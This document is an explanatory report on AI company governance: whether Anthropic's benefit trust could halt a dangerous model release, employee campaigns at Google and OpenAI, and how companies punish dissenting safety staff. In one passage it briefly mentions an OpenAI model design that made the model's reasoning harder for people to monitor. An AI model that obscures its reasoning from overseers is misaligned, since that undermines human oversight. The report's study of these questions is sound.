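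Fried and his co-authors also worry about the opposite failure, which they call the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. According to Fortune's summary, the risk is that such guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they intended. Anthropic's trustees also choose their own successors. If they mistakenly halted a model and a less careful competitor took Anthropic's customers, they might make the world less safe, and nobody could remove them without some form of override.

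The override can restrain trustees even if nobody uses it. If they expect the founders and large investors to unite against them, they may avoid decisions that would provoke both. Their position is strongest when those two groups disagree, and weakest when a delay would hurt everyone who owns stock.

Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share to pass to someone else. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions if that happened. This protection is weak because Delaware law makes the duty easy to satisfy.

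### Could the trustees stop a release?

Suppose Anthropic has finished a powerful model and Dario Amodei wants to release it in three weeks, but the trustees think it is too dangerous.

To overrule a decision, the trustees would first have to learn of it. Under the charter that loops describes, the trust receives advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. An ordinary release might not count as a transfer, because customers use the model over the internet without receiving the model itself. The trustees might still hear about a release because they advise the board and management, but what they heard would depend largely on what managers chose to tell them.

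If the trustees objected, they could not veto the release. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to block important decisions, but Class T stock has no vote on the matters that go to stockholders generally. The trustees can therefore block most decisions only by persuading or replacing directors. They would probably start by asking Amodei to wait, then take their case to the board.

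Even if the prospectus doesn't require a risky release to go to the board, the board could choose to review it. Its safety and risk committee would be the natural place to start. In October the committee had two members, both chosen by the trust: Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. According to Anthropic, Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he at least has experience with products that need a regulator's approval before they can be sold.

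If all four of the trust's directors agreed with the trustees, they could vote four to three to hold the model back, perhaps within a few days. The law would give them broad discretion to do so, but they would not have to follow the trustees' instructions.

If one of the four sides with Amodei, the release would go ahead by four votes to three. Removing that director would leave a three-to-three tie, which the chief executive breaks under the pre-listing charter unless he has a conflict of interest. To block the release, the trustees would also need a replacement willing to join the board during a dispute and vote against its best-known member.

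The legal step could be very quick because one holder owns the only Class T share, but finding a suitable person takes longer. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October. If the disputed seat belonged to a designated director, the nominating committee could also refuse the change and send it to an employee vote, and employees would need time to hear both sides. If the old director stayed on in the meantime, the company could release the model before the votes were counted. The trustees could shorten the process by keeping a list of candidates who had already agreed to serve.

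Other shareholders would have little influence in those three weeks. They could sell their stock or threaten to sue, but using the failsafe would require a vote across a listed company, which would probably take too long to organise before the release. The founders could not use their 50.1% to remove the trust's directors, so their best chance of beating the trustees would be to win over the staff.

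Even if the new board voted to stop the release, it would need managers to carry out the decision. If Amodei refused, four directors could dismiss him. They would then be in the same position as OpenAI's directors in November 2023, with full authority over a company whose staff might leave.

Anthropic's trustees could probably ask for an extra month of testing without threatening the business, but a year-long halt would put them in conflict with the plan the company presented to its investors. Mowshowitz, drawing on the prospectus, reports that Anthropic has $131 billion in cash and that its operations are profitable. But it has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, about six times its cash, and needs new models to help pay for it. He also reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to speed up its own AI research.

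The trust therefore has the best chance of influencing a release if it has already chosen directors who share its concerns. It can change the board's direction over months, but probably not in three weeks if the founders resist.

### The trust's record

The trust was slow to use its powers. Anthropic's lawyers described the trust's structure in 2023, but the first director it chose, Kreps, who headed the data company Confluent, did not join the board until 2024. By May 2026 the trust had filled four of the seven board seats, with Kreps, Liddell, Narasimhan and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

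That majority ended when Kreps resigned, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other stockholders, with Amodei able to break a tie. For more than four months, while the company was preparing to list, the trustees had the right to elect a majority but did not use it. loops thought they should "really get on filling that vacant seat". Finding a good director takes time, and the trustees may have seen no dispute coming, but the vacancy shows that the trust can lose its majority even if nobody opposes it.

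The trust is not publicly known to have replaced a director over a disagreement or forced management to reverse a decision. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The trustees may have changed decisions in private, and Anthropic may have avoided decisions it expected them to oppose, but the public record would look the same if the trustees had always agreed with management.

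The four directors the trust has chosen are experienced executives or public officials whom a large company would want on its board anyway. None made a career in AI safety, nor did any of the trustees serving in October. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This choice may be deliberate, since directors who have run large organisations could be harder for a chief executive to intimidate, but it leaves them more dependent on Anthropic's staff to explain whether a model is dangerous.

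### Secrecy and information

Stein-Perlman complained mainly that outsiders could not check the trust's powers, because the company had not published the agreement that created them. He suspected that anyone who read it might immediately conclude that the trust had no real power. He also pointed out that such an agreement could unintentionally leave the trustees powerless, since they have to act against people with enormous sums at stake.

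Two and a half years later, loops was still asking for the same agreement. The charter also implies that the trust is party to a separate, unpublished voting agreement, which might require it to appoint directors in certain ways. Bilanz reported in October 2026 that the terms governing the trust were undisclosed.

The prospectus answers part of this criticism. Stein-Perlman wrote before the trust had its promised majority, and the company has since told investors, in a document for which it is legally liable, that the trust elects and removes most of the board. That statement is hard to reconcile with a trust that has no power, and much more consistent with one that has real power most of the time but loses it in a serious dispute, which is closer to what Mowshowitz found.

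Publication would still leave the trustees short of information. They have to learn enough about a model to see that the board is making a mistake, and they are further from the work than the directors, who themselves rely on management. A right to notice helps only if it covers the decision in question and the notice comes early enough. The trustees would gain more from having some staff of their own, with access to test results before a release, than from another vote on the board.

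### What the November 2026 listing changed

The listing strengthened the founders most. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked its existing shareholders to approve extra votes for its seven co-founders.

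Before the listing, holders of preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. Earlier versions of the charter required the approval of either that director or 61% of the board for certain decisions. Investors have since lost that seat, and the Class F share now elects all three directors whom the trust does not choose. This change may weaken financial pressure on the board, which suits the trust's purpose, but it also leaves the board with one fewer director who answers to neither the founders nor the trustees.

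The trust kept its four seats, and its power may now be more useful to the founders than before. The founders and the trust choose every director, so an activist investor cannot win a seat without support from one of them. As long as they agree, Anthropic can accept lower profits for safety with little risk of investors taking control. The trust can protect the founders' freedom to be cautious much better than it can force them to be cautious.

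The listing also made it easier for shareholders to sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, by lowering the stake they need from 2% of the company to $2 million of stock. Shareholders who care about safety could use this right, as could those who think the directors have sacrificed too much profit.

Disputes will also be harder to keep quiet. A listed company generally has to disclose the departure of a director within four business days. If the trustees removed someone over a model release, investors, employees and competitors would soon know, and the share price could fall before the new board had met. Publicity could help the trustees if they had a clear warning to give, but if the share price fell, many employees would blame them for the sudden loss of wealth.

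### Would it have survived OpenAI's crisis?

Anthropic's design addresses one of the weaknesses that defeated OpenAI's directors in 2023. When those directors came under pressure to resign, nobody else could appoint like-minded successors, and the new board emerged from negotiations with the chief executive they had dismissed. If four Anthropic directors resigned, the trustees would still have the right to name their replacements, subject to any challenge over a designated seat, so opponents would have to overcome the trust as well as the board.

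The trustees are also more separate from the company's board than OpenAI's nonprofit is today, since the nonprofit's board shares most of its members with the company's. None of Anthropic's four trustees was a director of the company in October. OpenAI has moved a little in this direction with Paul Christiano, who attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, Stokel-Walker reports. But OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release directly, and Anthropic's trustees cannot. OpenAI's arrangement is better for a dispute over one model that must be settled in three weeks.

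Board vacancies are a danger in both designs. Departures from OpenAI's board made Sam Altman's dismissal possible, and at Anthropic one resignation moved the deciding vote from the trust's directors to the chief executive.

Anthropic's founders would probably be stronger opponents than Altman was. One of Altman's co-founders voted to dismiss him. Anthropic's chief executive and chair are brother and sister, and all seven founders jointly control a block of votes, which OpenAI's leaders never had. If the founders disagreed about a dangerous model, the trustees might find an ally among them with inside knowledge and standing among the staff. Otherwise, the trustees would have to persuade employees to side with outsiders against everyone who founded the company.

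OpenAI's board gave in to employees' threats to resign, and Anthropic's structure does not remove that pressure. Its researchers can still leave, and competitors would hire them. The vote on designated directors gives staff a formal way to object before anyone threatens to resign, which could settle a dispute with less damage. But it also means that trustees who lost an argument with employees could lose the board seat too, even if nobody resigned.

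## When have employees changed a company's decision by acting together?

Employees of AI companies have been most successful when they asked for something specific that required little sacrifice from the company. OpenAI's staff got their chief executive back in 2023, but investors were on their side and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Without allies like those, employees have persuaded Google to give up one military contract and probably helped to stop a $25 million political donation, but they have not kept frontier developers out of military work.

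The known cases probably make employees look more successful than they are, because outsiders may never hear of a petition that managers ignore.

### Google and Project Maven

Google joined Project Maven in 2017 to build software that could pick out people, vehicles and other objects in the US Department of Defense's drone video, a task analysts had been doing by eye. Most of Google's staff learned of the work in early 2018. Employees wrote a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and to promise that Google would never build warfare technology. More than 4,000 people eventually signed it, out of about 85,000 at Google's parent company, Alphabet. About a dozen employees resigned in protest. Nine engineers in the cloud division refused to build a security feature that Google needed for sensitive government work.

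Google at first defended the project as non-offensive. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who then ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later Google published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. This was narrower than the ban the employees had wanted, because Google said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

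The case for crediting the employees is strong. Google had defended the work until they objected, and Greene reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. Google also gave up little immediate revenue. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, when Alphabet's yearly revenue was over $110 billion, although some executives had hoped it would lead to much larger deals. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would comply with its AI principles.

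The campaign changed what Google did but did not stop Project Maven, which the Pentagon continued with other companies, including Palantir. In February 2025, less than seven years after making its promise, Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and a colleague explained the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The employees had won a policy, which management was free to rewrite. A contract or a clause in the company's charter would have been harder to undo.

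### Scarce skills and their limits

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, reviewed six years of campaigns by AI researchers and engineers and gave two main reasons for their successes. Their shared culture made it easier to agree on what to oppose. They also had bargaining power because many employers were competing for a small number of specialists. A company had to outbid its rivals to replace a specialist who left, and the specialist could expect to find another job quickly. Belfield considered the future of this activism uncertain because both conditions could change.

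The labour market still seems to favour AI specialists. Zhao Li, a New York University scholar of corporate political activity, told Mission Local in August 2026 that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic "have talent that's hard to replace". Li said they also had the information and money to act on their political opinions, and presumably had job security.

Scarce skills alone have not been enough for employees to change a company's decision. In February 2019 at least 50 Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel a contract, worth up to $479 million, to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets. Satya Nadella refused, saying that Microsoft should not withhold technology from elected governments. The year before, Amazon employees had failed to stop the company from selling facial recognition to law enforcement. Both groups worked in much the same labour market as Google's employees.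 But the headset contract was worth about 50 times as much as Google's first work on Maven, far fewer employees had signed the protest at Microsoft than at Google, and Nadella was willing to defend the deal in public.

A few employees whom a project cannot do without may also have more leverage than many sympathetic colleagues. Thousands of Google's signatories had nothing to do with military contracts, so Google could have carried out the work without them. But the nine cloud engineers could hold up a feature that future contracts depended on.

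### Military work since the pledge

Google's pledge left open how much of its AI would reach armed forces through ordinary cloud contracts. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking its leaders to cut off military users and set up a body to keep them out. They cited reports that Google was selling AI and cloud services to the Israeli military. Managers answered that DeepMind would not build weapons and that cloud customers had to obey Google's terms of use. The public learned of the letter only in August, when TIME magazine reported it and some staff said they had received no meaningful response.

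After Google dropped its pledge in 2025, about 300 DeepMind employees in London sought to join the Communication Workers Union. A union has members, officers and funds, so it can keep campaigning after a petition has ended. But a British employer that is legally required to recognise a union has to negotiate with it only over pay, hours and holidays. Members who objected to a military contract would still have to persuade managers or find another way to put pressure on the company.

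The next large campaign began with a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and lost its contract. On 27 February 2026, at the height of the dispute, news outlets reported that at least 300 Google and OpenAI employees had signed an open letter backing Anthropic and asking their own leaders to refuse the same demands.

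OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department almost immediately. Sam Altman said the agreement kept both limits. A few days later, OpenAI tightened the wording on surveillance after criticism from inside and outside the company. The staff may deserve some credit for that change. But the letter had called on the companies to stand together, and OpenAI's agreement made it easier for the government to do without Anthropic.

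Google also took on AI work for the Pentagon. According to Mission Local, Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, publicly resigned over that contract in July 2026.

Employees probably had less influence over military work in 2026 than in 2018, even though their skills were at least as valuable. Project Maven needed engineers to build something for the military. A frontier developer can now sell the military much the same general-purpose model it sells to everyone else, so it needs fewer willing engineers to fulfil a contract. Anthropic's experience also showed other companies that refusing the government could be expensive.

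### OpenAI's staff and the super PAC

OpenAI's employees had more success challenging political spending. They targeted Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political group that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not give to candidates or coordinate with them). Fortune (2025) reported that the group launched in August 2025 with $100 million and backing from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It planned to support AI-friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back.

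Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that the group expected $50 million from Brockman and his wife, Anna, half in 2025 and half in 2026. Brockman called the donation personal. Some employees saw it as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation.

Much of the argument concerned Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that imposes safety and reporting requirements on the largest AI developers. Bores ran for Congress in 2026 and narrowly lost the primary in June. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him, while groups that favoured safeguards spent more than $19 million supporting him.

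### From the May meeting to the 1 June statement

In May 2026, OpenAI employees took their complaints to Chris Lehane, who ran the company's global affairs team. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* cites one employee's account of a tense meeting at which staff pressed the company to clarify its relationship with that super PAC. Staff had also objected to some of OpenAI's own lobbying, including its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability.

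On 28 May, Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with the super PAC Leading the Future, announced that it supported an Illinois AI safety bill but criticised the bill's requirement for outside audits of frontier models. Gizmodo reported that, on the same day, Brockman publicly denied that OpenAI was funding the super PAC and said the money came from him and his wife.

On 1 June, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, showed employees a preview of a blog post (Lovely, 2026, *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*). The post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (OpenAI, 2026), said that the company had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns. It described the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as personal and said that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company’s views." It also criticised astroturfing, disguising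 an organised campaign as spontaneous public support.

Some employees who disliked the super PAC welcomed the statement, including Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, and Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, who pointed out that staff could now show it to people working in Congress. OpenAI had given them something useful while conceding little. In it, the company did not ask Brockman to stop donating, and it left employees and executives equally free to spend their own money on politics.

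### How separate was OpenAI from the super PAC?

OpenAI also said it did not direct Leading the Future or "have visibility into their operations". Transformer disputes that this account was complete. Lehane had advised on setting up the super PAC and its affiliates. People in AI policy circles believed he had picked Josh Vlasto, one of the super PAC's two leaders, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked.

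The strongest evidence against OpenAI came from Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI. On 3 May he told Transformer in a text message that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", although they dealt directly with Vlasto and the other leader, Zac Moffat.

Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffat and Vlasto alone made the decisions. OpenAI's spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. She added that Lehane had been consulted at the start but was not currently involved.

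Leamer may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president, which would reconcile his first message with OpenAI's denial that it had paid anything. His second message is harder to reconcile with the claim that the donors had no influence. No public evidence shows that the company made a payment, but Lehane's early role makes the separation look less complete than the statement suggested. Employees had asked for an explanation of the relationship, but the one they received was incomplete.

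### The second $25 million

Ten days after the statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about how Leading the Future kept reflecting on the company and distracting people there. He wrote that he and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". He did not announce this publicly, but The New York Times published the message on 30 September.

Some employees had meanwhile begun to fund opposition to the industry's political spending. Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, reported on 19 June that tech workers and unions had launched a super PAC of that name with $5 million to counter that spending. By mid-July, seven OpenAI employees had given it more than $215,000, according to Fearn. Of that, $200,000 came from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who had worked on reducing AI's harms to society. He told WIRED that four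 years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that held companies accountable.

The employees could not match their president's money. Guardrails Alliance reported receipts of about $742,000 up to 30 June, roughly a hundredth of the nearly $76 million for Leading the Future's main super PAC. But the donors studied AI's risks for a living, so politicians may have taken their support more seriously than similar sums from other donors. Mission Local found that OpenAI staff also gave directly to candidates who favoured regulation, including $86,000 from 16 employees to Bores.

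Fearn quotes two views of the donations. Sneha Revanur of Encode, an AI policy group, thought they suggested that OpenAI's staff felt able to oppose their leaders openly. That impression looks weaker after October, when Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Bruce Freed, who runs a group that campaigns for disclosure of corporate political spending, argued that boards should consider how an executive's personal politics affect the company's reputation, a question that employees had taken up themselves.

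### Did the employees change Brockman's mind?

Lovely reconstructed the dispute from internal Slack messages, and the article's title says employees "forced" Brockman to back down. Guardrails Alliance more cautiously credited pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI, although it had an interest in claiming a victory.

Brockman's message is good evidence that employees influenced the decision, and executives who give way to staff rarely leave such a clear record of their reasons. He told colleagues privately, months before the press found out, that his reason was the effect on people at OpenAI.

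The second $25 million, however, was already late before the May meeting. Leading the Future had said in February that it would arrive by the end of March, but it did not. Brockman may have had doubts by then, or he may just have been slow to pay. In a May interview he said he disagreed with some of the group's spending.

Some other explanations don't fit the dates well. The donations to Guardrails Alliance probably came after Brockman's message, since the group launched about a week later. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, places Brockman's decision amid a broad public backlash against AI and data centres. The backlash had begun by June, but some of the events Yildirim mentions came later, including an open letter from about 100 Democratic campaign workers urging their party to refuse the super PAC's money.

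Employees therefore probably helped to stop the second donation, but "forced" may be too strong a word. The accounts by Stan, Fearn and Transformer describe complaints, a meeting and donations to a rival group, but no threat to resign or refuse work. Brockman could also give in without OpenAI losing a contract or a product.

The decision hurt Leading the Future but did not cripple it. The $25 million it did not receive equaled about a third of what its main super PAC had raised by the end of June. But the group kept the Brockmans' first $25 million and had also received $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz.

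A change in OpenAI's own lobbying may have mattered more. In the weeks after employees complained about the Illinois liability bill, the company dropped its support for that bill and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger safety bill. Build American AI also endorsed SB 315, after it had passed, and Leading the Future came out in favour of the RAISE Act after spending millions to defeat the act's co-author. Transformer reports this sequence but does not show that the employees caused it. OpenAI may have wanted to back a bill that was likely to pass. If the staff did influence the company's position, they may have indirectly shifted a super PAC's position too, which would matter more than one cancelled cheque.

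### Pacing the Frontier

A month and a half after Brockman's message, staff from several companies addressed the US government instead of their employers. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on 28 July, concerned the possibility that AI systems would soon do most AI research. The signatories saw "a real risk" that capabilities would then grow faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the government to "support an international effort" to develop technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

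To pace development means to control its speed, which could include slowing it down. The AI staff who signed the statement asked for the ability to slow down or pause development later. They did not ask anyone to do so now, as Stan (2026) notes in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, though some headlines called the statement a demand for a slowdown. The tools needed might include ways to check whether a rival company or country was keeping to an agreed limit, since few would accept a limit that others could secretly break.

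The number of signatories rose from 1,134 at the launch to 1,171. They included some of the most senior people in the industry:

- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and several of his co-founders
- Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer
- Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI
- Anca Dragan, who led AI safety and alignment work at Google

According to the letter by Korbak and colleagues, 394 signatories worked at OpenAI, about a third of the total. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and was hiring quickly, so at most around 9% of its staff signed. By comparison, 97% of staff signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return.

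Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. OpenAI told CNN that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and Anthropic was "glad to see broad agreement", according to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond. On the day of the launch, Altman said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt.

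By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been cooperating on safety for several weeks, according to Yildirim, and were reportedly setting up a body to write safety standards. OpenAI was also backing two bipartisan bills that would require independent audits of AI companies. These steps fit the spirit of the statement, but audits and industry standards are not the international effort that the signatories had requested, and a company can pass an audit without slowing its AI development.

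The statement's influence is also hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier. The break-in gave companies and politicians an urgent reason to act even without the statement, and OpenAI cited it as one reason for its August pause. The statement may have helped by giving people a word for what they wanted and showing them how many others wanted it.

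### When leaders sign too

A petition normally puts pressure on a company's leaders. Amodei could hardly be pressuring himself, so *Pacing the Frontier* looks more like support for leaders who already held its view. Its argument also fits this reading, because it describes companies as being under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. On that account, executives might want to go more slowly but fear that a rival would overtake them. They and their staff could then both want the government to coordinate a limit, without either making concessions to the other.

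Sceptics could add that the request suited the companies well, because it let their leaders show concern about the speed of AI development without delaying any model, and left the next step to someone else. A petition asking OpenAI to postpone a particular training run would have been a much harder test for its leaders, and fewer of them would probably have signed.

Executives' signatures also make the total harder to interpret. An engineer who signs after the chief scientist takes almost no risk and may even please a manager. A thousand such signatures are weaker evidence of strong feeling among staff than a few hundred gathered against management's wishes. But the senior names were an advantage in trying to persuade the government, because officials could not dismiss the statement as the complaint of a disgruntled minority.

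The statement could still put pressure on leaders later. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since become chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. An opinion is common knowledge among a group when each member knows that the others hold it, and knows that the others know this too. Employees who privately favour slowing down may stay silent if they think they are alone, but they can see from a public list that they are not. In the threshold model of petitions, this makes it easier for the first few people to act next time.

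Schulman went further than the statement, and also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. If OpenAI or Anthropic opposed a workable pacing rule, their staff could point to their leaders' signatures or the companies' endorsements. The pressure on companies may have been more immediate at Meta and Google, where senior people signed although their employers had not publicly backed the request. So far, the statement is better evidence that staff and leaders agreed than that employees changed a company's decision.

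### Comparing the campaigns

The number of signatures does not predict the result well. Google gave up Project Maven after less than 5% of Alphabet's workforce had signed, while a similar proportion of DeepMind's staff signed in 2024 without changing policy. What a company or its leaders would lose by giving in seems to matter more. Google could easily replace the revenue from Maven's first contract, and Brockman was giving up a donation he had apparently come to regret. Military work later became more valuable to the companies and more dangerous to refuse.

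Employees have also found it easier to get a company to take a single action than to keep a promise over time. Once Altman had returned to OpenAI, staff did not have to keep pressing for it, and Google could not renew its expired contract without starting a new dispute. Managers keep a promise about future conduct only as long as they find it worthwhile, unless someone outside management can enforce it.

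| Campaign | Request | Who took part | Threat | Company's response | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | End the work and never build warfare technology | Over 4,000 of about 85,000 | About a dozen resigned | Let the contract expire and pledged not to build AI weapons | Pledge dropped in 2025 |
| Microsoft, army headsets, 2019 | Cancel the contract | At least 50 | None stated | Refused | No change to reverse |
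| OpenAI, Altman's dismissal, 2023 | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | About 747 of 770 | Mass move to Microsoft | Reinstated Altman; three directors left | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, military users, 2024 | Cut off military access | Nearly 200, about 5% | None stated | No change of policy | No change to reverse |
| Google and OpenAI, military limits, 2026 | Refuse mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | At least 300 | None stated | Both took Pentagon contracts; OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms | Unclear |
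| OpenAI, Leading the Future, 2026 | Explain the company's ties to the super PAC | Number of critics unknown; seven funded a rival group | None reported | OpenAI distanced itself; Brockman withheld a second $25 million | Yes, as of 1 October 2026 |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | US support for tools to control the speed of AI development | 1,171, including 394 at OpenAI | None | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Too early to tell |

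## How can companies punish dissent, and what protects employees?

A company can punish one person or a small team much more easily than hundreds of employees who object together. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around 1 October 2026, two months after it endorsed the staff statement *Pacing the Frontier*.

US law protects some employees who report dangers to the government or their managers, but it gives much less protection to those who take the same concerns to outside experts or journalists.

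### How a company can raise the cost of objecting

Employment in California is normally "at will", which means a company can dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid, or for no reason. An employee who suspects retaliation usually has to go to court and argue that the real reason was unlawful.

A dismissed employee loses unvested equity as well as salary. Suppose an engineer has a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years. If the company dismisses the engineer after 18 months, $1.5 million has vested and the engineer loses the other $2.5 million.

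Frontier developers also require staff to keep company secrets. They have good reason to, since a rival could copy a model's design, but safety evidence is often hard to separate from trade secrets. A researcher who wants to warn that a new kind of model is harder to monitor may have to describe how it works. A non-disparagement clause goes further and forbids criticism of the company, even if it is true and based on public facts.

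A private company can also punish dissent through equity that people have already earned. It may claim a right to cancel the equity, or decide who can take part in the next tender offer. Former employees who can't sell their equity can't use it to pay a lawyer, even though it is valuable on paper.

Foreign employees who dissent may risk their right to stay in the country. Many foreign engineers in the United States hold H-1B visas, which depend on an employer's sponsorship. If they lose their job, they generally have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave. A sought-after researcher could probably find work in that time, but a dismissal for leaking might put other employers off. This risk can discourage dissent even if managers never mention visas.

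### OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. Under company documents that Vox later published, departing employees had 60 days to sign a release of legal claims or forfeit their profit units.

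Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worked on AI governance, refused to sign. He said the equity he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published corporate documents from 2023 that he had signed and that gave the company these powers, though his signature doesn't prove he had read every clause.

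Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, and it released them from the non-disparagement terms unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. Publicity probably worked so quickly because the threat also made profit units worth less to current staff and recruits. OpenAI also gave up little if it had never used the power to cancel units.

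In June CNBC reported that OpenAI's rules for share sales had favoured current employees over former ones, and OpenAI said it would treat both groups alike. In July Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements contained non-disparagement terms. It said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted researchers to be able to raise concerns inside their companies and in public without fear of retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). Six of them signed anonymously. The Verge summarised four requests to the companies:

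- Do not create or enforce non-disparagement clauses.
- Provide a verifiably anonymous way to report problems.
- Allow current and former employees to raise concerns in public.
- Do not retaliate against whistleblowers.

The signatories' boldest request was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other ways of raising the concern have failed. They accepted that companies still need to protect trade secrets. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law deals with illegal conduct, while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal.

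In July, whistleblowers from OpenAI told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's severance and nondisclosure terms were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). The commission's rules bar even private companies from obstructing employees who want to report suspected securities violations to it. Senators also wrote to OpenAI, noting that it required its suppliers to have strict non-retaliation policies and asking whether it followed the same practices itself (Senator Schatz's office, *Letter to OpenAI*).

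### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang had co-led a programme on safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough) and coined the term "pacing".

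They had also spoken publicly about AI's dangers in September. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) quotes Korbak's post of 11 September, in which he called himself "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and said he was very happy to be allowed to say so. A day earlier, Balesni had said there was a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans.

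By then OpenAI was investigating a leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal, traces the investigation to a September article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. The design reportedly improved performance but made the model's reasoning harder for people to see. That month, OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside OpenAI, partly through disappearing messages.

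OpenAI said publicly that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure. OpenAI also claimed that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), which paraphrases and partly quotes the company's statement, OpenAI denied that the dismissals "were about safety concerns or speaking out".

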